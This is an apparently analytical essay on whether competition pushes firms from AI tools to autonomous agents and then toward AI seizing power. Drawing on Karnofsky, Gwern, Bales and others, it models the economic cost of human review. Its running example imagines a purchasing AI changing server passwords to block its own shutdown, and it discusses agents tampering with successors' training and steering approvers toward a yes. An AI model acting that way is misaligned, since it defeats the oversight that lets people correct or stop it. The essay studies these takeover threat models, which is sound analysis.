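# Does competition for autonomous AI lead from delegated power to seized power?

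## What is the difference between giving AI power and AI taking it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how much they can do without anyone's permission. A chatbot's answer changes nothing in the world until a person acts on it. Other systems send emails, run software or spend money, sometimes for hours with nobody checking the individual steps. Companies and governments are handing more work to such systems, and researchers ask whether people could lose control of them. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised this worry in the early decades of computing.

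Researchers call the feared outcome loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term for any scenario in which advanced AI systems come to operate outside human control with no clear way back, whether people passively ceded control or the systems actively undermined it. Some writers connect these two routes, arguing that competition first leads people to give AI systems power willingly, which then makes it easier for some systems to take the rest. Judging that claim requires some terms, several of which people in the field use loosely.

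### Tools, supervised systems and agents

Suppose a furniture maker uses an AI system to buy timber, screws and varnish. At first the system recommends orders based on stock levels and suppliers' prices, and an employee, the buyer, places every order herself. A year later the system fills in the orders and sends each one once the buyer approves it. Then the company drops the approval step, and the system orders alone while the buyer reads a weekly summary. Finally the company decides to switch the system off, and the system prevents it, say by changing the passwords to the servers it runs on.

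The first form of the purchasing system is tool AI, which gives information or proposals and leaves every action to a human. (The grantmaker Holden Karnofsky argued for building advanced AI this way in 2012.) The second is a supervised system, which can act, but a human must approve its consequential actions or be able to stop them in time. The third is agent AI, or an agent, which carries out actions itself over many steps without approval of each one.

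A human in the loop must approve each action before the system takes it. A human on the loop watches the system act and may intervene. This weaker arrangement counts as supervision only if the human can step in before the damage is done, which depends on the task. The furniture maker can cancel a timber order until the lorry leaves the yard, but a payment to a fraudulent supplier may be gone within seconds. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) therefore ask for stricter controls on tasks that nobody can undo, such as executing a financial trade or deleting a database, than on tasks like drafting an email.

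Engineers have graded automation on finer scales since at least Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea vehicles, as *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) recounts. The car industry has its own levels for self-driving. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels, each named after the user's role. An operator directs the work and calls on the AI for help. A collaborator plans and works alongside the AI. A consultant supplies preferences and expertise while the AI leads. An approver signs off only on risky steps, and an observer only monitors.

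The furniture maker's buyer starts as an operator and ends as an observer. In between, the company might ask her to approve only orders above 10,000 euros, which would make her an approver in the strict sense. But the last stage of the story, where the system prevents its own shutdown, is not on the scale. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers *design* an agent to operate without its user. They treat it as a deliberate choice, separate from how capable the agent is, and nobody chose to have the system change the passwords.

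### Acting alone and steering towards an outcome

Definitions of AI agents tend to combine two properties, pursuing goals and operating with little human oversight, although a system can have either without the other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues), for example, describes an agent as a system that performs complex tasks and uses tools "to pursue goals with little to no human oversight".

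In this argument, autonomy means acting without approval. A system is goal-directed if it chooses actions because they bring about some outcome, and changes its plan when the first one fails. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of a chess-playing AI, which is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A language model trained only to reproduce the patterns of human text has no such preference, though the further training that turns it into a useful assistant typically gives it some goal-directedness.

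The purchasing system could come in any of four versions:

| | Needs approval | Acts without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Not goal-directed | A program that fills in the same monthly order for the buyer to sign | A rule that orders 2,000 screws whenever stock falls below 500 |
| Goal-directed | A planner that looks for the cheapest way to keep the factory supplied and submits each order to the buyer | The same planner with authority to place the orders |

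The screw rule is fully autonomous but harmless in one respect, because it does not work around obstacles. If the supplier closes, it will keep sending orders to the old address rather than look for another supplier. It would not obstruct a technician who came to delete it, because nothing in it connects deletion with an outcome to avoid. The supervised planner does look for ways around obstacles, but the buyer must approve each one. Her approval is an imperfect safeguard, since a planner that steers towards approval might learn to word its proposals so that she says yes. Only the planner with authority to order has both a reason to work around people and the means to do it, so the argument from delegation to seizure needs both properties.

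*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates agents separately on autonomy, the complexity of the goals they can pursue, generality, and efficacy, which is the ability to affect the environment. It illustrates efficacy by comparing a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes trades worth millions. Both may have the same aim, to make money, so a firm can turn the first into the second by granting it access, without changing its goal.

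Goal-directedness is the more disputed of the two properties. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises attempts to infer goals from behaviour and attempts to find them inside the model, and concludes that nobody can measure the property objectively. If that is right, it is hard to test with a single number whether competition favours goal-directed systems, though one can still observe whether a particular system finds a new supplier after the old one closes. Another objection, which goes back to the philosopher John Haugeland, is that nothing has goals unless it cares how things turn out, and that caring requires a body and a social life. A notion of goals that doesn't require caring seems enough here, since the planner's passwords have been changed whether or not it cares. When researchers say that an AI "seeks" or "resists" something, they describe what it does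 and leave open whether it experiences anything.

### Where delegation ends

Delegation, in this argument, means that people or institutions knowingly hand decisions or resources to AI. Tomašev and colleagues define delegating a task as transferring authority and responsibility along with the work, which raises the question of who answers for the result. Economists have long studied the risks of delegation as the principal-agent problem, in which someone (the principal) entrusts a task to someone else (the agent) whose motives differ, and who may withhold information or serve other interests. A human purchasing manager who takes gifts from a timber merchant is a clear example.

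An AI system seizes power when it takes or keeps power against the will of the people entitled to it. It can therefore seize power without acquiring anything new. The furniture maker's system already controlled the purchasing budget when the company tried to switch it off, and it kept that control after the company had withdrawn its permission.

In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), an agent that acts on someone's behalf does so under a mandate, a recorded authorisation that the principal can revoke. The paper calls an agent autonomous, in a stricter sense than usual, only when no mandate is in force and no principal retains authority over it. By this standard, the system that orders alone is still working under delegation, however rarely the buyer looks at the summary. Authority can also disappear without being seized. If the furniture maker went bankrupt and everyone forgot about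 the purchasing system, it might carry on with no principal even though it had never defied anyone.

An awkward case falls in between. Suppose the company keeps the legal right and the technical means to switch the system off, but has dismissed everyone who knew how to buy timber. The managers don't dare revoke the system's mandate, because the factory would stop within a week without it. This is still delegation, since the system has done nothing to oppose them, but they would struggle to reverse it.

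### Why AI can gain power without humans losing it

In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) uses "takeover" only for cases where AI systems actively seize power and disempower humanity in doing so. This definition excludes cases where a group of people uses AI to dominate everyone else, or where AI makes the world too complicated for humans to steer. It also combines two claims, that AI systems gain great power and that humans lose theirs. Most of the debate had focused on the first claim, and Bales asks whether the second follows from it.

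Giving AI power does not automatically take power from people, because "power" has two meanings. Power-to is the capacity to do things, and power-over is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not. Power-over is always held over someone, and it disempowers that person when it is illegitimate. Bales borrows the example of a good basketball coach, who has a great deal of power over the players but does not disempower them. One person's power-to can grow without reducing anyone else's. A researcher who discovers a cure for cancer grows rich and can do more as a result, and the patients can do more too.

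The usual case for expecting AI systems to seek power concerns power-to. Money, computers and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a goal-directed system has a reason to acquire them whatever its goal is. Researchers call this instrumental power-seeking. Bales argues that anyone who concludes directly from this that humans will lose out switches from power-to to power-over partway through the argument.

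The argument can be repaired in two ways. The first is that AI systems might want power over people, either to use their labour or to stop them from switching the systems off. The second is that the systems might acquire so many resources that people are left with too few. The first repair needs rather particular conditions. The systems must be strong enough to control humans but weak enough that human labour or resistance still matters to them, a range that Bales calls the Goldilocks zone. This repair also works most easily if force is more effective than trade, which is far from certain, because a system that attacks people invites retaliation, including from whatever AI those people still control. The second repair doesn't need the Goldilocks zone, but it depends heavily on how broad the systems' goals are. A purchasing system that aims to hold as large a timber reserve as possible, forever,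 has a use for all the world's timber, while one that aims to fill this week's orders has little use for it.

What people would lose also varies, and Bales separates three forms of disempowerment:

- Domination is illegitimate power of AI systems over humans.
- Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a decent life, including food, shelter and social ties.
- Disenfranchisement is the loss of human influence over where civilisation goes.

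If AI systems ran the rest of the galaxy and left humans in charge of the Earth, people might live very well and still have no say in what happens beyond it.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humans can also lose control without any AI gaining it, for example when a poor automated system replaces the people or instruments an institution relied on to know what was going on. If a furniture maker's stock system reports the wrong figures, the company loses control of its purchasing without the software gaining control of it.

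Bales lists ten claims on which the case for radical disempowerment relies, though it does not need all of them. One is that humans will voluntarily hand substantial power to goal-driven systems, so delegation is one of the premises in the case for takeover. He concludes that the existing arguments for the ten claims are speculative and that the matter remains unsettled.

### The argument in five links

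Writers usually present delegation and seizure as rival accounts of how humans might lose control. In the seizure account, AI systems take power by force or deceit. In the delegation account, known as gradual disempowerment, AI replaces people step by step and human influence declines "without any coordinated power-seeking" (*Gradual Disempowerment*, 2025).

The sequential view makes them stages of one process: competition produces delegation first and thereby makes a later seizure more likely. It relies on competitive selection, the tendency of people to copy, buy and fund whatever performs better, so that its traits spread. It also relies on some systems being misaligned, which means that they pursue aims their developers or users did not intend. The argument has five links:

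1. Agents outperform tools. A furniture maker whose system places orders gets its timber sooner than a rival whose system only recommends them.
2. Human oversight is costly, so firms and states remove it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that oversight can undercut the main selling point of agents, which is that they operate on their own.
3. Competition favours goal-directed systems. The planner that finds a new supplier when the old one fails beats the fixed rule.
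4. Some of these systems are misaligned and seek power. One of them treats the company's plan to replace it as another obstacle to keeping the factory supplied.
5. Power that people have already delegated helps such systems to take the rest. The purchasing system can change the passwords because the company gave it the administrator's account.

A recent version of the argument comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) applies the reasoning to the companies that build the most advanced AI. AI agents begin by assisting the researchers. As the agents improve, the tasks humans still do become the slowest part of the process, and competition pushes the companies to hand those over as well, until no human remains in the loop. The companies cannot guarantee that their agents are aligned,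 so one may unknowingly give a misaligned agent control of its research. That agent could then tamper with the training and testing of its successors. This version does not need the third link. It attributes misalignment to the shortcomings of present training methods, so competition need not favour systems with goals of their own.

The general argument can fail at several points, with different results. If firms find that human approval is worth the drawbacks, people keep a veto. If competition removes that approval but rewards systems that stick to narrow instructions, humans may still hand over most decisions, but no system will have a motive to keep control of them. The fifth link makes delegation a step toward seizure. If it were false, both could still happen, but they would be separate dangers, and slowing delegation would not help prevent seizure. Even if all five links hold, the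 argument shows only that delegation raises the chance of a seizure, which could still be small.

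## Why would an AI that acts beat an AI that only advises?

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The institute expected a highly capable AI to be an agent that maximises some quantity in the world, so that everything would depend on choosing the right quantity. Karnofsky objected that it had overlooked a safer design. Google Maps, for example, plans routes far better than he could, but it only scores the possible routes and displays the best one, without acting to achieve a goal. The driver can ignore its suggestion.

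### Displaying the answer or carrying it out

Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs with two steps. Both first calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given a data set. A tool then shows the user that action, its likely consequences and some alternatives, whereas an agent carries the action out. If programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can leave out the execution, and Karnofsky thought that nearly all existing software allowed this. He saw no reason to expect such a tool to deceive anyone, because neither of its steps is an instruction to maximise the parameter.

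Karnofsky had worked out the idea a year earlier with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute. In *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), he sketched the program in a few lines of code. It predicts the outcome of every possible action, scores each outcome against what the user asked for, and reports the highest-scoring action. Only the prediction function would need abilities beyond those of existing people and computers.

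Tallinn replied that anyone could turn this program into an agent by adding an outer loop that repeatedly queries it for the best next action and carries that action out. He added that if several groups had such systems, competition would put each under enormous pressure to reduce the time its system spent waiting for a human. Karnofsky agreed but didn't think the point very relevant. He expected the first reckless owner of such a system to use its advice to take control of the world before anyone else caught up.

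In 2012 he gave another answer to the worry about races. He argued that someone who released an agent to get ahead of rivals would be ignoring ordinary caution and would be unlikely to apply the institute's safety theories either, so the remedy was to stop people from launching unsafe agents. This concedes that people might not stick to tools. He also answered the worry that a tool would need to act to collect data. He suggested that the tool could propose what to collect, and that its developers could stop reviewing particular steps once those steps had proved reliable. That is a small step towards delegation, and the furniture maker stopped requiring its buyer's approval in much the same way.

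### Users want the result

By 2017 the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen had published a reply, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern argues that agents are worth more to their users than tools, and that being able to act also makes a system more intelligent.

The economic half of the argument is that people want results more than advice. Someone who asks Google Maps for a route wants to be at the destination, ideally without having to drive. An investor wants profits, and even excellent advice on which stock to hold for the next few microseconds would be out of date before she had read it. A person using a tool still has to do the rest of the work, and as the AI gets faster, that person accounts for more of the total time. This is an instance of Amdahl's law, a rule about bottlenecks in computing.

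People can also make the result worse. In "advanced chess", human players compete with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players no longer had to be grandmasters, and they mostly picked among moves that several programs suggested. Gwern writes that from around 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games. Chess suits his argument unusually well, because everything that matters is on the board. The furniture maker's buyer, by contrast, may hear that a supplier is close to bankruptcy long before any data shows it.

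Another of Gwern's examples supports a slightly different conclusion. YouTube used to choose recommendations by predicting the next video a user would watch. It then switched to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn more of a numerical reward. In 2019 the work's lead author called the change YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years, because the new system took account of what its recommendations led users to do later. The new recommender was more goal-directed than the old one but no more autonomous, since it still only showed people videos. The case therefore gives some support to the claim that competition favours goal-directed systems, but little to the claim that agents beat tools.

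Gwern accepts that laws, fear of rare disasters and worries about hacking may slow the adoption of agents or stop it in some places. But he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain, and he expects firms to prefer agents unless they are considerably worse. His reading list includes Eric Drexler's opposing argument that narrow tools will win economically.

### Acting in order to learn

Gwern also argues that a system should get better even at answering questions if it can choose what to compute, what data to gather and what to try. The simplest example is active learning, in which a system picks the examples it learns from instead of receiving them at random.

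Suppose boards warp above one sharp threshold of dampness, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the furniture maker wants to find it. If the company tests boards at random, it will need about 100 to locate the threshold to within a point, because a test helps only when the board is close to the threshold. A system that chooses its tests can start with a board at 50, go on to 25 or 75 depending on the result, and keep halving the remaining range. It needs only seven tests, since 2⁷ is 128. For ten times the precision, random testing takes about ten times as many boards, while the system that chooses its tests needs only three more.

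The number of examples needed to reduce the error to ε grows like 1/ε when they are random, and like log(1/ε) when the system can choose them. Gwern takes this result from a survey by Burr Settles, who gives it for a toy problem. If boards of equal dampness sometimes warp and sometimes don't, the system has to repeat its tests and gains less from choosing its examples.

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, shows what a system can gain by trying things out. It first learned to predict the next move in a database of human games. Then it played against itself and learned which moves led to wins. Gwern credits self-play with taking it from professional strength to a superhuman level, partly because it could explore positions absent from the human games. Programs that learn only from human games can have serious trouble with a "ladder", a chase across the board. Good players don't start a ladder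 when they can see it will fail, so the data contain no examples of how to respond when someone starts one anyway.

In 2011, Karnofsky doubted that trial and error could produce general intelligence. He wrote that it works for chess because programmers know the rules and can simulate the game, whereas general intelligence would seem to require a perfect simulation of the whole world. AlphaGo does not settle whether he was right, because the rules of Go are also fully known.

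Gwern uses the word "action" very broadly. It covers choosing training examples, deciding to keep computing on a hard question, and attention, the mechanism by which a neural network gives more weight to some parts of its input. None of these has to change anything outside the computer. AlphaGo practiced in simulated games, and in its public matches a person placed the stones. The system that tests boards could likewise ask a carpenter for each one. So the examples show that it helps to let a system choose, but a human could still approve its choices. A human can't do that when a system makes thousands of small choices an hour, but then the case for autonomy rests on the cost of human time, as it did in the economic half.

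Language models are a harder case for Gwern's argument. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak pointed out that developers spent the vast majority of the computing power on training these models to continue a text. He argued that this produces a general problem-solver with no aims of its own, which an agent can use for intelligence as a driver uses a forklift for strength. The agent might be a person, or an AI that developers make by training the same model further. On this view, most of an agent's intelligence comes from a model that is not itself an agent and that many rival agents can share. Gwern's view is closer to this than his title suggests. He calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch", though the least bad way to learn to control something complex.

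### The superset proof

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof. An agent can turn itself into a tool by taking no action except to communicate. Where actions don't help, it therefore does as well as the tool, and where they do help it does better. Let T be the set of strategies open to a tool, A the larger set open to an agent, and V(s) the value of a strategy s. Since A contains everything in T,

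max V(s) over A ≥ max V(s) over T.

This is certainly true of the best strategies that exist, but a firm gets whichever strategy training has found. Suppose the tool's best strategy is worth 90 and training reliably finds it. The agent's best strategy is worth 100, but training finds only one worth 80. The inequality still holds, but the firm should buy the tool.

Gwern states some of these conditions himself, saying that the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting and must look far enough ahead for its exploration to be worthwhile. He concedes that agents are harder to build and can take much more computing power to train, and he says their advantage comes in the long run, as hardware and data sets grow. Exploration is also more expensive in some settings than in others. AlphaGo could lose a million practice games at no expense beyond the electricity, but a purchasing system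 that learned by experiment would waste money on a lot of the wrong varnish.

The proof also assumes that nobody reacts to what the agent could do. A bank might share the furniture maker's account data with a program that can't move money but refuse it to one that can. The agent would then do worse because it can move money, even if it never does. Regulators and insurers can have the same effect. An agent can also ask for approval, so its best strategy may be to submit every large order to the buyer. The proof therefore gives no reason to expect that the best system will always act without approval.

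The proof also doesn't address safety, because V counts only what the developers chose to measure. By the same reasoning as in the proof, an agent can do everything a tool can do and more, so the worst it can do is at least as bad as the worst a tool can do. If V leaves out something people care about, such as their ability to switch the system off, a larger set of strategies may contain more ways to score well by sacrificing it. Tools are dangerous too, because people who trust a tool check its answers less. Gwern cites the researcher Stuart Armstrong's point that the summary of a plan may not mention the drawback that matters most to people.

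### When the best advice is to build an agent

Armstrong's short post *Tools want to become agents* goes further. In it, someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources the user controls, such as money, energy and influence. The AI is also one of those resources, and the best plan uses the most effective ones. For almost any goal, then, the best plan is to turn the AI into an agent that pursues it, and this plan gets better as the AI becomes more capable. The plan needn't be that explicit. It could be a complicated scheme that turns the AI into an agent as a side effect, or an arrangement in which people consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

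If the furniture maker asked its purchasing tool for the cheapest way to run purchasing, the answer might well be to let the tool place the orders, and that could be good advice.

A reader objected that a tool told to do a finite task and stop has no reason to create an agent that carries on. Google Maps, for example, gives only the route it is asked for. Armstrong answered that the instruction to stop applies to the tool's own calculation, and that a tool can still suggest a plan that makes it an agent before it stops. Each seems right about a different kind of system. A route planner searches only over roads, so it can't produce a plan about itself, but a general planner that takes questions in plain English isn't limited in that way. Another reader complained that the hypotheticals were vague, and Armstrong agreed that the real question was how far his toy example generalises.

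The title also overstates the argument. Armstrong writes that the tool is "motivated" to have people make it an agent, but ranking a plan first is different from trying to bring it about. In Karnofsky's design, the tool displays a plan with its predicted consequences, and the user can reject the plan. The argument still gives us reason to expect that good advice will often be to delegate more.

### Letting the AI out on purpose

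People might accept such advice even if they knew the dangers. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), the researcher Kaj Sotala pointed out that a dangerous AI doesn't have to escape confinement if its owners release it. Some owners might do so because they think confinement wrongs the AI, or because they trust it too much. Others might be desperate, since people losing a war may prefer a dangerous AI to certain defeat.

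Sotala gives competition as the main reason for letting an AI act on its own. Companies have long automated whatever they could, and a company that puts an AI in charge of something has to give it enough freedom to do the job. A company that refuses will probably lose to competitors that accept this. Sotala expected the pressure to appear while AI systems were still narrow, and to grow as they became more general.

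The damage a malfunction could cause, however, is a reason not to let AI act autonomously. Sotala argues that large established companies may hold back because they have a lot to lose, which gives startups an incentive to gamble on autonomous AI as a way to beat them. Few startups need to be willing. If each of 20 independently had a 10 per cent chance of taking the gamble, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. But the established companies would have to follow only if the gamble paid off.

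Sotala cites automated trading as evidence that firms accept such risks. Knight Capital lost $440 million in 2012 because of a software fault. The case does not fit his startup argument very well, since Knight was an established trading company and agreed to a takeover by a rival before the end of the year. Knight delegated carelessly and lost out to a competitor, but automated trading continued.

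Sotala also describes a confined AI that ends up making the decisions anyway. The people it advises may lack the time or confidence to check its advice, and officials can avoid blame by always following it. He mentions robots that detect snipers and point them out to soldiers. If the soldiers always fire where the robot points, arming it removes only a formality. Google Maps is a mild example. Gwern calls it a "secret agent" because enough drivers follow its directions to change the traffic, and Google presumably keeps adjusting the service to increase its use. It is still a tool in that drivers make every turn themselves. But when people follow advice without checking it, a tool is almost as fast as an agent, so an agent has little to gain over it, and the tool is not much safer.

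### How laboratories train and sell their models

By a loose standard, Gwern's prediction came true early. Huyen (2025) already counted ChatGPT as an agent because it could search the web, run code and generate images. A stricter test is whether the leading laboratories sell systems that work through long tasks without someone approving each step.

Anthropic advertises its models as able to do long, complex jobs with little supervision. Its *Claude Fable*, the product page for a model released in June 2026, offers an agent that can work "for days at a time", delegate to sub-agents and check the results. The page promises complex office work with "minimal oversight" and finished documents for the customer to review. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) advertised a later version largely by the jobs it had done, such as designing three working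 electronic devices and formalising the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. In *Claude Fable 5又炸到谁了？*, the journalist Yu Yang (余, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the model started from an empty folder, coordinated more than 1,000 sub-agents for eight days and produced an operating system that starts up on a laptop.

The prices reflect the same market. Agents repeatedly send a model the same material, and in September 2026 Anthropic cut the price of rereading stored input by 75 per cent. According to TechSpot, the company expected this to make typical work about 25 per cent cheaper and heavily agentic work up to 45 per cent cheaper. All of this is a seller's account of its own product, and it doesn't show how many customers let the model run unattended. But it shows that a leading laboratory expects its customers to pay for results, and they are doing so, as Gwern's economic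 argument predicted.

Some evidence also supports the intelligence argument. The models now choose how much to compute. *Behold Mythos!*, a review of the June release, lists a feature that adjusts the depth and length of the model's reasoning to the question. Anthropic also had the model play a card game, *Slay the Spire*, while keeping notes in files. The notes improved its play three times as much as they improved that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8. This is only one game, and writing notes is a nearly harmless action, but the result fits Gwern's expectation that the benefit of acting grows as systems improve.

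Training has moved in his direction too. When OpenAI introduced its programming agent Codex in May 2025, it said it had trained the underlying model with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks. Two months later, xAI announced that it had taught Grok 4 to use tools through reinforcement learning, and that it had run this kind of training on the same scale as the initial training on text. These models still begin by learning to predict text, as in Barak's forklift analogy, but for Grok 4 at least, that stage no longer uses nearly all the computing power.

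Karnofsky turned out to be right that calculation and execution can be separated. Willison (2026) quotes an OpenAI engineer, Gabriel Chua, who describes an agent as a model plus instructions and tools, inside a program that can execute tasks. That program is roughly Tallinn's outer loop. Without it, the same model only answers questions. Developers can also keep the loop and put a person inside it. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for developers, has advice for those who approve steps as the agent works and for those whose agent stops before the job is done. A furniture maker can therefore run the same model as an adviser, a supervised system or an agent, and supervision mainly requires more of the buyer's time.

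## How much does human oversight cost, and what is gained by removing it?

If an AI system needs an hour to prepare a furniture order, a buyer who takes ten minutes to approve it adds little delay. If the system needs only seconds, her approval takes up almost all the time between the request and the order. The argument for removing human oversight begins with this shift.

### The slowest step

Amdahl's law gives the gain from speeding up one part of a process. Suppose humans take a share h of the total time and the machine takes the rest, 1 − h. If the machine becomes s times as fast, the total time falls from 1 to h + (1 − h)/s, so the whole process speeds up by a factor of

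1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

However large s becomes, the human's part takes the same amount of time, so the overall speed-up can never exceed 1/h. In Gwern's example, a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading algorithm needs for each decision, so improving the algorithm can at most double the speed of trading.

For the buyer who spends ten minutes on each order, the gain from dropping her review depends on how long the AI takes:

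| AI's time per order | Total with review | Total without review | Gain from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 70 minutes | 60 minutes | 1.17 times as fast |
| 6 minutes | 16 minutes | 6 minutes | 2.7 times as fast |
| 36 seconds | 10.6 minutes | 36 seconds | about 18 times as fast |

Her review takes a seventh of the total time at the start, so a company that keeps it can never become more than seven times as fast as it was. In the last row, the AI is a hundred times faster, and so is a rival with no review step, but the company that keeps her review is only 6.6 times faster.

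Reviews in real companies can take much longer than ten minutes. According to *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), the average change to Google's software needs about an hour of active attention between being sent for review and being accepted. If an agent wrote such a change in six minutes, skipping that hour would make the process 11 times as fast.

But h is the human share of the whole process, including the parts that neither people nor AI can speed up. If timber takes three weeks to arrive, a ten-minute review is about 0.03 per cent of the wait, and no competitor will win by skipping the review. The speed argument is therefore strong for software or electronic trading and weak for much ordinary business.

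### Many tasks at once

A company can keep the system working during reviews by having it prepare the next order while the buyer reads the last one, but she still needs just as long to review each order. In an eight-hour day she can review 48 orders, while a system that needs 36 seconds for each can prepare 800, so the company would need 17 buyers to keep up with one system.

Before it hires them, orders pile up. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, treat the reviewers as a queue, using a standard formula for the average wait before anyone looks at a task:

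W = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × m.

Here m is the average human time per task, ρ is the share of the reviewers' time that the work fills, and c² measures how much the time varies from task to task. If reviews average ten minutes and c² is 1, an order waits ten minutes when reviews fill half the buyer's day. The wait rises to 90 minutes when reviews fill 90 per cent of the day, and to more than three hours at 95 per cent.

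Some errors get past the reviewer and return later as repairs, so the human time per task varies more, which can lengthen waits even when the average time falls. Suppose tasks arrive at random, one an hour on average, and each takes exactly 30 minutes by hand. With AI, each task takes ten minutes to review, but one in twenty comes back and needs another 200 minutes. The average human time per task falls from 30 minutes to 20, yet the average wait before work starts on a task rises from 15 minutes to 29, because other tasks have to wait during the occasional long repair.

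In this model, a reviewer with a long queue does best to let more drafts through unread, since every minute spent on one draft delays all the others. Bartolucci and Vivo find that AI can rescue an overloaded team only if review and expected repairs together take less human time than doing the work by hand. The need for repairs is a reason not to drop review altogether, because the same people may have to fix the errors review would have caught.

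Software companies already face such queues. Programmers submit changes as "pull requests", which colleagues normally review before adding them to the program. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites GitHub's report that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026. It also cites a study of 22,000 developers by Faros AI, which sells analytics to software teams. From each organisation's period of lowest AI use to its period of highest use, the median time in review rose by 441.5 per cent, and the number of changes merged without any review rose by 31.3 per cent.

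The queueing model predicts this, but evidence from public projects on GitHub is more mixed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that agents' changes go unreviewed more often than people's do, but that the unreviewed share has been falling steadily. Those projects seem to be getting better at reviewing agents, although a recorded review may have been only a glance.

### When a review is worth its price

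A firm may gladly pay for a slow review if it prevents larger losses. Let e be the share of tasks that the AI gets wrong, d the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, L the loss from an error that gets through, and c the price of a review, including the cost of any delay. Review pays when

e × d × L > c.

Suppose a reviewer costs $90 an hour and each review takes ten minutes, so a review costs $15. The AI makes errors in 2 per cent of tasks and the reviewer catches half of them, so one review in a hundred prevents a loss. If an error costs $1,000, the average review saves $10 and the firm stops reviewing. If an error costs $10,000, the average review saves $100 and the firm keeps reviewing. The firm breaks even when an error costs $1,500.

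Even careful people can miss half of an automated system's errors. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* mentions flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots failed to correct the automation about 55 per cent of the time, although they had the information they needed in front of them.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives an equivalent rule for software that reads invoices and similar papers. Review pays only if

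q < 1 − r − c/L,

where q is the probability that the software's entry is correct and r the probability that the entry is still wrong after review. The right-hand side depends on the loss, so it makes no sense to set one level of confidence above which every entry goes through unread. The amount to be paid deserves more checking than a reference number. The formula also covers reviewers who introduce mistakes of their own. If they add as many as they remove, review doesn't pay even when it is free.

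Better AI makes review harder to justify. If the error rate falls from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent, the loss at which a $15 review breaks even rises from $1,500 to $15,000, though each remaining error does as much harm as before. But firms tend to give better systems bigger jobs, which raises L, the loss from an error. Whether firms keep review depends on whether the error rate falls faster than L rises, and that probably differs a lot between firms.

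The cost of checking an AI's work also has to be compared with the cost of doing the work by hand. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a paper on AI in regulated firms, makes this ratio its central question. Checking a figure that the AI has copied from a form takes far less time than finding it, so the paper concludes that the AI is worth using even if someone checks every figure. In work that depends on judgement, checking can take nearly as long as deciding, and full review then removes most of the saving. A firm in that position can either do the work without AI or give up full review.

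Reviewers also weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that skimming is a rational choice for a reviewer when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, even if she means to be careful. It cites experiments in which people checked more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious to them. A firm can therefore pay for a full review and get a much less thorough one.

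### Losses that fall on other people

Suppose the firm bears only a tenth of a $10,000 loss, rather than all of it, and its customers or neighbours bear the rest. The average review still prevents $100 of damage, but it now saves the firm only $10. Since a review costs $15, the firm correctly calculates that it will save money by dropping it.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy on this problem. They expect AI to make doing things cheap and human verification to become the scarce resource. In their model, the cost of verifying a task is

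w × t / S,

where w is the verifier's wage, t is the time until the outcome shows whether the work was right, and S is the verifier's experience. A programmer learns of some errors within milliseconds, while an investment in a young company may take years to fail, and someone has to answer for it in the meantime. Experience makes verification quicker, but experienced people also cost more, and their wages may rise faster than their speed.

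A firm verifies a task if doing so costs less than the firm's budget for verification, which depends on how much of any damage the firm would have to pay for. Catalini and colleagues call it "privately rational" to deploy AI unverified when it is cheaper than a worker and verification is too expensive. Chatbots and image generators may have spread first because users could check the results in seconds.

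They expect the shortage to get worse. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing it, so a firm that automates routine jobs trains fewer future reviewers. Experts who correct an AI's output also produce data that developers use to automate more of the experts' work. This account is plausible, but it is a theory, and one of its assumptions seems too strict. The model counts only verifiable AI work as productive. A purchasing system that gets 98 orders in 100 right is useful even if nobody checks them, which is partly why companies are tempted to skip the checks.

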